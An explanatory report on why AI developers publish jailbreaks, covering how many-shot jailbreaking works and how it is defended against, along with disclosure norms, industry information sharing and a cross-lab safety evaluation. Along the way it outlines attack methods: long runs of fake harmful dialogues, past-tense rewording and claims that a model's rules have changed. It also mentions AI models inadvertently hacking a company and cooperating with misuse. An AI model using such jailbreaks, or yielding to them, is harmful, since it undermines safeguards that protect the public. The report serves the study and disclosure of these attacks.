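# Why AI developers publish jailbreaks of their own and competitors' models

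## What a developer's jailbreak publication is

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. Since 2024, several of the companies that build the leading models, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, have published jailbreaks that work. Some of these reports cover the company's own models, some cover a competitor's, and several cover both. A developer's jailbreak publication is any report of this kind.

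Publishing jailbreaks seems odd because AI companies sell their models partly on the strength of the safeguards, and publication shows customers, regulators and potential attackers how those safeguards fail. A company could fix the flaw and keep quiet. It may instead publish to warn others who have the same flaw, establish rules for how developers disclose flaws, sell safety products, attract researchers, or improve its standing with regulators. Critics say the reports are mainly a way of looking responsible. How plausible these explanations are depends a good deal on how much publishing harms the company, which is often less than it appears.

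### Safeguards and how they fail

Developers build safeguards in layers. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and add safety classifiers, separate AI systems that screen inputs and outputs and block the harmful ones. Anthropic says that when the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, detect a hacking request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 responds instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model family released that July, describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through.

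When a model has several layers of safeguards, the statement "the model failed" is ambiguous. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the classifiers switched off rarely refused the requests in a test about evading biological screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. A company could truthfully describe that early variant as vulnerable or secure, depending on which layer it was describing.

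The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given jailbreak. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated attacks over 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models, each from a different vendor, agreed. On the attacks that all three Anthropic models faced, the rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. The testers used a different attacking model in the Fable 5.1 round, so its rate is not strictly comparable with the other two. OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited the gain to better training of the model itself. OpenAI's 91.5% can't usefully be compared with the 2.72% for Fable 5, because the requests,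 attacks and judges all differ.

An average also doesn't show whether one jailbreak works on nearly every request, which matters most to an attacker. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow one unblocks a single behaviour. Someone trying to build a weapon needs many answers in a row, so a jailbreak that produces one rude reply doesn't help them. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores breadth, how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

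The choice of where to draw these lines is partly commercial. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an outsider announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after launch, and Anthropic said it was not a real one. Anthropic may well have been right, but it also wrote the severity scale and has a product to protect.

### How breakable models are now

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has been testing frontier systems since November 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, UK AISI reported that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It also found that safeguards had improved. Its testers tried to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to help with biological misuse. They jailbroke the older system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but the newer one took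 over seven hours of expert effort and required them to invent a jailbreak.

That progress is uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's testing, Davies (2025) reported that one model took around five hours to break on biological misuse but around 10 minutes on other harmful requests. More capable models are also not much safer. In data from a public attack competition, a standard test of capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort and money each company puts into its defences.

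Testing in 2026 found a wider gap between companies. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI ran 1,000 random and 500 expert-built combinations of known techniques against four flagship models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Random search found 63 for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an estimated average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. With experts choosing the combinations, the counts rose to 385 and 231.

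The two zeros do not show that any model is unbreakable, as Timm and colleagues caution. They left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which matter most against strong defences. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated adaptive attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and says it extended its defences to cover the ones it found. Resistance can also decline. In November 2026 OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of two GPT-6.2 models after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse.

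A developer that admits its model can be jailbroken reveals little if well-informed customers are already nearly certain that every model on the market has some universal jailbreak. The UK government had said as much when it announced the institute's findings, noting that every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. Customers don't know how much the jailbreak costs, how broadly it works, or how long it went unrepaired. On cost alone, Timm and colleagues estimate that models differ by more than a hundredfold. A developer can admit that a jailbreak exists without disclosing any of these details.

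Developers can even win praise for their candour. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these safety documents at length and is often severe with OpenAI, said in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that it was good the company had reported the worsening resistance plainly.

### Whose model, and by what route

The harm a developer risks by publishing a jailbreak depends heavily on whose model it breaks. If it works only on the developer's own model, the developer bears all of the harm, since customers can move to a rival, regulators know which company is responsible, and attackers know where to try the method. The developer can reduce the harm by fixing the flaw first, or by publishing it together with a new defence, in which case the report also serves as a product announcement.

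A developer loses much less by announcing a flaw that all the leading models share than one found only in its own. Customers cannot avoid a shared flaw by switching to another leading model, and the developer that reports it looks more alert than those that did not. That developer also chooses the publication date, so it can have its own fix ready while rivals are still working on theirs. Advance notice, a private warning to the affected developers before publication, reduces that advantage.

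A developer that publishes a jailbreak that works only on a rival's model loses little reputation and may gain by comparison. But the rival can retaliate by testing the developer's models, and readers may suspect that the publication is marketing. Outside testers avoid most of these pressures, but they can still have connections to the companies. For example, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on Anthropic's classifiers, thank FAR.AI for red teaming versions of the system (attacking them on purpose to test them). FAR.AI later ranked an Anthropic model among the two most robust. Readers should know about this connection, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong.

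How a developer publishes a jailbreak also matters. A research paper has named authors and a method that other researchers can examine. In a blog post, the company controls the wording and reaches customers and journalists directly. In a joint evaluation, two developers test each other's models, and each has a reason to be fair because the other is also writing up its results.

Developers also receive private reports of jailbreaks, which the public may never see. OpenAI says that it gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, model variants with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors to help the institute find universal jailbreaks. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how a private report can become a public one. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied an updated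 variant, which refused every request in the screening test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, the model went on sale on 17 November, and the public summary appeared on 2 December. Timm and colleagues published abridged transcripts and gave the affected companies unredacted ones. The published cases are a sample that the companies have largely chosen, and outsiders cannot count the reports that stay private.

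The rest of this report refers to the cases below. The last began with jailbreak claims about Fable 5. The news site Forkast reported that the US government restricted the model in June 2026 over jailbreaks and lifted the controls on 1 July.

| Date | Company | Case | Whose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Anthropic | Many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that uses very long prompts | Shared flaw |
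| April 2024 | Microsoft | Crescendo, an attack that escalates over a conversation | Shared flaw |
| June 2024 | Microsoft | Skeleton Key, an attack that talks a model into loosening its rules | Shared flaw |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Constitutional Classifiers challenge, an open invitation to break a new defence | Own |
| August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Joint evaluation of each other's models | Rival's, by agreement |
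| June–July 2026 | Anthropic | Fable 5: disputed jailbreaks, government controls, a proposed severity scale | Own |

None of these is a pure case of a company exposing a rival's model without its consent. Half involve flaws shared by several companies' models, which a company can announce with little harm to itself.

### What it means for a company to have a motive

From here on, "motive" means a benefit without which the company would not have published. People who argue about why a company published something often mean different things. Some mean the reason the company states, such as helping others defend themselves, and others mean whatever the company gained, such as press coverage or job applications. Neither settles much, because stated reasons are easy to write and almost any successful publication brings benefits that nobody planned for.

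Suppose a company publishes a jailbreak when the total benefit to it exceeds the harm. A benefit is then a deciding one if the company would not have published without it. As an invented example, publishing does 10 units of harm through lost trust and extra attacks, and the company's leaders value warning the field at 6, sales of a related safety product at 5, and recruiting at 2. The total benefit is 13, so they publish. Without the warning the total would be 7, and without the sales 8, so in either case they would not have published. Without the recruiting it would be 11, and they would still have published. Warning and sales are therefore both motives, and recruiting is a welcome extra. There is no need to choose between the noble motive and the commercial one, because the decision to publish required both.

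If every rival shares the flaw, the harm to the company from publishing falls to 4. The company would then publish even if any one benefit were removed, and either warning or sales alone would be enough. Even someone who knew the company's reasoning perfectly could not single out one benefit as the motive. Real companies don't keep such tallies, and the benefits overlap, since a useful warning also impresses recruits. But the less publishing harms a company, the less the fact that it published can show about why.

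The people who write a company's papers also have their own reasons for publishing. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Daniel Zhu with running all the experiments and writing the paper, and Zihan Wang with implementing Boundary Point Jailbreaking and running it against deployed safeguards. Wang is also listed as a contributor to the Constitutional Classifiers++ defence. For someone in that position, attacking and building safeguards are parts of one job, and a published attack earns professional credit. The employer decides whether to allow the release, delay it, or cut it. An author may write to warn the field while the employer approves the paper because it will help to sell a classifier. When their motives differ, the employer's explains the publication, since the employer could have stopped it.

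## Warning the field

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a blog post of 2 April that accompanied a research paper, has a section on why the company published a jailbreak that worked on its own models and its rivals'. Anthropic gave four reasons, which together make an argument for publishing:

1. The flaw is hard to fix, and a fix will come sooner if more researchers know about it.
2. The attack is simple, researchers had already studied shorter versions of it, and long inputs were getting a lot of attention, so others would probably find it soon.
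3. Current models can't yet do catastrophic harm. Future ones might, so developers should work on stopping jailbreaks now.
4. Developers and researchers should get used to sharing such flaws openly.

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) accepted that malicious actors "can easily adopt" the method, but judged that the benefits of disclosure "currently outweigh" the risk. Their wish for a habit of sharing would apply to any flaw, but their claims about the fix, rediscovery and the danger are specific to this one, and later work bears on all three.

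### How the flaw works

Many-shot jailbreaking exploits the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At the start of 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and by April 2024 some held a million. An attacker fills the window with invented dialogues in which an AI assistant answers harmful questions, then asks a real one, which the model tends to answer too.

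Anil and colleagues tried prompts with up to 256 of these dialogues. On Claude 2.0, five dialogues didn't work at all and 256 worked consistently. On a set of yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 were enough for all five models they compared, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. They also measured how the probability P of a harmful reply changes with the number n of dialogues, and found that on average it follows a power law:

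−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

A smaller −log P means a harmful reply is more likely. C sets the model's initial resistance, α sets how quickly that resistance falls as the dialogues accumulate, and K is a floor on −log P. When K is close to zero, an attacker needs (C/L)^(1/α) dialogues to bring −log P down to L. If α is 0.5, doubling C quadruples that number. Raising C only delays the attack, because context windows had just grown by a factor of hundreds. A lasting fix would shrink α towards zero, so that no realistic number of dialogues would be enough.

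Anthropic tried fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on examples of harmless responses to the attack. This raised C and left α almost unchanged, so it "merely delayed the jailbreak", as Anthropic wrote in the post. Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. Anthropic reported in the post that one such method cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Anil and colleagues explain in the paper that this method puts a written warning before and after the user's text. Both figures come from one category of request, deception, with 205 dialogues in the prompt. Putting examples of refusals ahead of the prompt lowered the rate only from 61% to 54%. The researchers had not yet measured how much the warnings would worsen answers to ordinary questions.

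### What later researchers found

In July 2024, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* cited the Anthropic paper and reported that Meta's own mitigation had largely neutralised the attack, even with 256 dialogues. That may have been too optimistic. The results were for the largest Llama 3 model, and outsiders later broke the smallest one, Llama 3.1 8B, with only 64 dialogues. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured a 63.5% success rate for that attack in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026).

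The finding that fine-tuning only delays the attack has not fully held up either. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Ackerman and Panickssery, who also co-wrote the original paper, combined fine-tuning of the same small Llama model with a filter that removes the markers showing who is speaking. On three of their four test sets, adding dialogues no longer made a harmful reply more likely. On the fourth, they projected that the attack would succeed at around 256 dialogues, about four times as much text as the model could accept. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests. One likely reason for the better result is that they trained on prompts with up to 65 dialogues, while Anthropic had stopped at ten.

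Researchers still disagree about the cause. Anthropic attributed the flaw to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that the length of the input mattered most and that the text did not even have to be harmful, which in-context learning alone doesn't explain. Chen and colleagues argue that the dialogues act like a temporary round of harmful training. Their defense adds one fixed example of a refusal after the user's question. On the small Llama model, this cut the attack's success rate to 4.2%, while the same example placed at the start of the prompt left it at 58%. That fits Anthropic's 2024 finding that refusals placed before the prompt did little to stop the attack, while warnings on both sides of it helped a great deal.

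The plain form of the attack is now weak against the strongest models. Chen and colleagues found that with 256 dialogues and no added defence, the attack succeeded 10.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that harmful examples in ordinary question-and-answer form never got past OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the same content framed differently got past it 58% of the time.

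Publication also helped improve the attacks. Academics built a stronger variant, and in one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons on the small Llama model, it succeeded 96% of the time, against 74.8% for the original. Even so, most of this later work supports Anthropic's argument for publishing. The flaw was hard to fix with the training methods of early 2024, and people outside the company built on its published measurements to find better ones.

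### Whom publication reached

Anthropic had already warned its competitors, who were best placed to fix their own models, before it told the public. In the post, it said it had briefed other AI developers and shared the details in confidence with many researchers at rival companies and universities. In the conference version of the paper, Anil and colleagues mention a meeting with "many large language model providers" at which they presented the flaw and possible fixes. If warning was a deciding motive for going public, the warning must have been meant for readers Anthropic had not briefed.

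An invitation list drawn up in San Francisco could easily have missed readers such as Kim's and Chen's teams, who work mostly at universities in Asia. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are a stronger reason to publish. The attack worked on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which thousands of people could run on their own machines, and no list of providers would cover them all. Publication also put pressure on any company that had heard the briefing and done nothing.

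The warning had less practical value for ordinary business customers. The basic attack required access to a model through its API, the programming interface that software developers use, because chat apps such as ChatGPT did not let users insert invented dialogue. Anthropic says it briefed the companies that run these APIs.

Policymakers also heard about the flaw, in a slightly inaccurate form. *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2024), an AI-generated entry in the AI incident log of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, lists Google DeepMind's models among those affected. Anil and colleagues had left those models out of their comparison because Google's service did not provide the probabilities they needed.

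Anthropic could hardly have described this flaw without revealing the method. It called the attack "disarmingly simple", and anyone told that a long run of bad examples wears down a model's refusals knows more or less how to carry it out. The company could have withheld supporting detail, such as which variations still worked and the finding that adding other known jailbreaks made the attack effective with shorter prompts, but that detail matters to defenders too. A developer who had fine-tuned a model so that the attack needed a longer prompt might think the problem solved, and the finding showed that an attacker could shorten the prompt again by combining jailbreaks.

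Some researchers publish their results but restrict their materials. *LongGuard* (2026), a study of how safety classifiers fail on very long inputs, calls its findings "double-edged" and allows access to its test set only for safety research. This approach suits a study whose test material would save an attacker a lot of work. It would have achieved little for many-shot jailbreaking, since an attacker could have an unrestricted open model write the dialogues.

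### Whether others would have found it

Much of the attack was already public. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* describes how earlier researchers used ten harmful examples to raise the success rate on Vicuna, an open model, from 1% to 87%. The next step was to try more examples on stronger models, which new, larger context windows made possible. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which Anil and colleagues cite as concurrent work, studied prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples as a way to improve performance.

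On the other hand, Meta's researchers had looked for trouble in this area and missed it. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023), published about six months before Anthropic's post, they reported attacking their own long-input chat model, inspecting the results by hand and seeing no significant added risk. Even if the idea looks obvious now, others might have taken a year to find it, though nobody can know how long it would have been.

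The length of that delay matters because a flaw isn't worth publishing just because attackers will probably find it anyway. Suppose that developers need F months to fix a flaw after a private briefing but only f months after publication, and that attackers would find it unaided after R months. Attackers can then use the flaw for f months if the company publishes, and for F − R months if it only briefs developers privately. Publishing therefore shortens the danger only when R is smaller than F − f, the number of months it saves in fixing the flaw.

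In a made-up example, a fix takes ten months if the flaw is kept private and six if it is published. If attackers are two months from finding the flaw, publishing cuts their window from eight months to six. If they are eight months away, publishing widens it from two months to six. Among other things, the example leaves out attackers who would never have found the flaw and defenders who can watch for attacks once they know about it. But it shows that the rediscovery argument works only if publicity speeds up the repair, and the evidence for that is mixed. Outside researchers clearly built on Anil and colleagues' paper. Meta had its fix by July 2024, but the paper doesn't name the companies that were briefed, so Meta may have started before it was published in April.

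### More dangerous models

Anthropic wrote in April 2024 that it did not think leading models "yet pose truly catastrophic risks", but that future ones might. Anil and colleagues added that few organisations were using models in high-stakes areas such as defence and health care, but they expected the number to grow quickly.

The developers say the position in 2026 is different, at least for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI and Anthropic joined Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others in an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Some of the signatories sell the models in question, so they are not neutral, but there had also been an actual incident. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's models had inadvertently hacked Hugging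 Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers.

Jailbreaks have also become more useful. Getting past a model's safeguards used to make its answers noticeably worse, an effect researchers call the jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues measured it for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. The tax shrank as the models became more capable, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort lost very little performance under nearly all the attacks. The tax was larger on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues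 warn developers not to rely on the tax when assessing risk.

They also found that most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the danger of publishing now varies widely from one jailbreak to the next. Describing an attack that every leading developer already blocks does little harm, however capable the models are. Publishing a working, unpatched jailbreak for a model that can break into computer networks could do much more harm, and the 2024 argument does not support it. Anyone who defends it today needs a new argument or a fix that is already in place.

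### A warning without the method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly warned that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Disclosing these weaknesses posed the same problem as disclosing jailbreaks, which is how to help defenders without helping attackers. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rest on different mathematics. Both companies brought forward their own move from several years out to the first half of 2027.

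The companies also pointed out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which is some evidence for this, although they did not say whether the weaknesses were the same. Anthropic had used the likelihood of rediscovery to justify publishing an attack in 2024, but in 2026 the companies used it as a reason for defenders to hurry, and they kept their methods secret.

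Defenders needed to know the attack in 2024, because nobody had a good repair for many-shot jailbreaking and outside researchers could not look for one without that knowledge. In 2026 the repair was already in published standards, and an engineer can install it without knowing what is wrong with the old algorithms. Publishing the method would have helped attackers far more than defenders.

Anthropic had drawn the line in a similar place in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two new attacks in some detail. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era, and the other works on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. A company that cared only about warning people would publish details of harmless findings and withhold the methods behind harmful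 ones, but so would a company that wanted credit for its models' abilities without blame for the consequences. Readers therefore can't tell from this rule which kind of company Anthropic is.

Outsiders cannot verify a warning that doesn't name the algorithm. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who discussed the July results on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), explained that an attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. Subtler results call for computer-checked proofs and for experts to confirm that the proof addresses the right question.

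They can't easily judge the severity either. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compared two US government notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The companies didn't say whether the discoveries affected the branch of mathematics that Bitcoin depends on. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and fell back the same day.

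### What a publication written only to warn would contain

Someone writing only to warn would begin with what readers have to do. They would name the systems at risk, say how badly the flaw affects the versions now in use, and describe the best available remedy and its drawbacks. They would explain the method only in as much detail as readers needed to test or repair their own systems. They would leave out everything else, including their reasons for writing.

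The December statement comes close to this. It is short and mostly about the threat and the response, though a few lines defend the companies' practice of testing what their models can do to cryptography. It is vague about which systems are at risk in order to keep the method secret.

Anthropic's 2024 post fits this explanation less well because it includes more than a warning needs. The comparison with ordinary in-context learning looks academic, and the paper's university co-authors had their own reasons to want a full scientific account, but the comparison also helps explain why fine-tuning failed. The section on Anthropic's motives is harder to explain as a warning. Nobody needs it to protect a model, and it makes the company look responsible, though it may also encourage other developers to share what they find.

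The post's omissions matter more. Anthropic's figures for the attack's success were for Claude 2.0, but it was already selling Claude 3, so customers could not tell from the post how vulnerable the current product was. The company said it had put some mitigations in place on its own systems but did not say which. It illustrated the attack with a sample dialogue but described its most effective remedy only as "classification and modification of the prompt". Readers had to open the paper to learn that this remedy was a few sentences of warning placed around the user's text, which someone running an open model at home could have added the same afternoon.

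## Setting norms of disclosure among rivals

Anthropic published its many-shot jailbreaking research partly to get developers used to sharing such flaws openly. A company trying to set this norm benefits later, when other companies follow its example, so it might publish even a jailbreak that nobody urgently needed to hear about.

A company can want a norm of disclosure out of self-interest. If it publishes its findings and five rivals do the same, it gets five companies' findings in exchange for its own. If the rivals read its findings but don't publish their own, it helps them and gets nothing back, and the exchange breaks down.

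Disclosure norms differ in whom they benefit. Telling the affected developers before publishing protects the users of every model, whichever company found the flaw. Judging companies by how much safety research they publish benefits those with many safety researchers, though it may also do some good. Letting the developer decide when a flaw becomes public benefits all developers and hardly anyone else. One way to tell whom a norm benefits is to look at how a company acts when someone else finds an embarrassing flaw in its model.

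### Where advance notice comes from

The norm of advance notice comes from software security. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has taken in reports of software flaws, worked on fixes with all the affected companies, and published advisories once the fixes were out. Traditionally, the person who found a flaw agreed to an embargo of a few months and then published. The finder could privately warn other affected parties in the meantime, and no company could keep the finding secret permanently. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, call this a hard-won compromise between researchers and software companies.

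Early on, jailbreak researchers borrowed the custom of disclosing flaws to developers. When academics published an attack on the leading chatbots in July 2023, they disclosed it to the developers, and an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times (2023) that the company appreciated this. Anthropic briefed its rivals before publishing many-shot jailbreaking. It also asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each of them (*Responsible Disclosure Policy*, 2025).

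An embargo works best when a fix is likely to arrive before the embargo ends. Software makers can usually write a patch, but Anthropic has acknowledged that jailbreaks are harder to find and patch than software flaws. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples.

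A case from June 2026 supports disclosure deadlines, at least for narrow jailbreaks. Amazon researchers found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had a new classifier ready within three weeks that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. Many-shot jailbreaking took much longer to fix, so a single deadline for all jailbreaks would be too short for some and needlessly long for others.

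### Private sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to reach all of them, and CERT was not set up with AI models in mind. The developers built their own channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. In June 2026, its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026).

The Forum began informally. It arranged for researchers at other member companies to receive notice of several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing, and did the same for OpenAI's reports on malicious users. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers three kinds of information:

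- flaws in models, including jailbreaks
- threats, such as people trying to break into or manipulate a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking

Sharing is voluntary, and the agreement covers only serious risks to national security and public safety, so a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear would not qualify.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. Competitors that share information privately can be accused of collusion, so a company's lawyers might otherwise have blocked the exchange.

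Anthropic's hope that developers would get used to sharing was therefore realistic, although the Forum already had a mandate to set up such a channel in July 2023, before Anthropic published its paper on many-shot jailbreaking. But the companies now share privately, whereas Anthropic had argued for openness. Private sharing gives members most of the benefit of each other's publications without the embarrassment of public disclosure. Since March 2025, Anthropic has had a standing channel for warning five of its largest competitors in confidence.

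The channel doesn't reach every developer. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is not among the six members, and its Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to break in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests. In the progress update, the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It didn't say how many jailbreaks the members had exchanged or how many fixes had followed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the channel, since outsiders currently can't tell whether it is active.

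Governments may hear about flaws through the same kind of informal contact. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a developer might brief an agency on early findings from its own red teaming, with both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. Such briefings could help officials a good deal, but they would not directly inform the public.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

On 27 August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own internal safety tests on each other's released models that summer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of its own o3 and o4-mini, which reason step by step before they answer, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, so the results mostly cover the models' own refusals.

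For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI (2025) took 60 questions on topics that its policies prohibit and disguised each one in about 20 ways, such as by translating it or adding distracting instructions. An automated grader scored each reply for "badness". OpenAI then averaged 1 − badness over the most harmful tenth of the attempts, so that hundreds of easy refusals could not offset a few serious failures.

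The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers then reviewed a large sample of the supposed failures and concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the gap. The grader tended to fail replies that steered the user towards something lawful instead of refusing bluntly, and it made this mistake more often with Claude. OpenAI could have published only the raw scores and let readers conclude that its models were safer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker than the rest even after allowing for such errors.

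The Claude models' most common real failure was answering harmful requests that the tester had reworded as questions about the past. Many-shot prompts, an attack Anthropic had published 16 months earlier, mostly failed against them.

In another test, OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving away the answer, then tried to talk it into giving the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did very well, beating Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or sympathy but was more likely to accept a claim that the rules had changed. OpenAI's o3 showed the reverse pattern. OpenAI also found that its own models did better when the instructions came in a developer message, which Claude didn't offer. It used the results without developer messages for the comparison, which was again the fairer choice.

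Anthropic's half of the exercise also found that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company reported that the other's models were seriously misaligned, meaning that the models pursued aims their developers didn't intend.

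Both companies gave norm-setting as a reason. OpenAI said it wanted to find gaps it might otherwise miss and show how laboratories can work together on safety. It added that laboratories should keep holding each other accountable. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to help alignment evaluation mature and establish best practices, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

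The exercise did OpenAI less harm than it might seem, because Anthropic criticized models that OpenAI was already replacing. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that month, and its post repeatedly pointed to GPT-5's improvements. Each company also chose its own tests and wrote up its own results. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models far better than the other's.

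Even so, the joint evaluation is better evidence of norm-setting than a company's post about its own flaw. Each company let a rival publish criticism of its models, and each corrected or qualified results that would have flattered it or confirmed the other's weaknesses. A company that only wanted good publicity could have got it more easily. However, the arrangement is limited to companies that agree to take part.

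### The papers Google DeepMind reportedly held back

In April 2025, five months before the joint evaluation appeared, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. This embargo protected Google's competitive position, whereas a security embargo gives the affected company time to fix the flaw.

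Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* summarises a report in which researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing its own models performing worse than others, and also work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. One of the papers reportedly described vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. Holding back bad news about a rival's product is harder to explain than holding back bad news about one's own, because Google stood to gain from it. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the worry was that such a paper would look hostile.

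That worry makes sense if Google expected OpenAI to retaliate by publishing flaws in Gemini. Developers may all prefer a quiet truce in which none of them publishes another's flaws. That would also be a norm, but it would leave their customers less well informed. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this problem by agreeing in advance to criticise each other and publishing on the same day, so neither could mistake the other's report for an attack.

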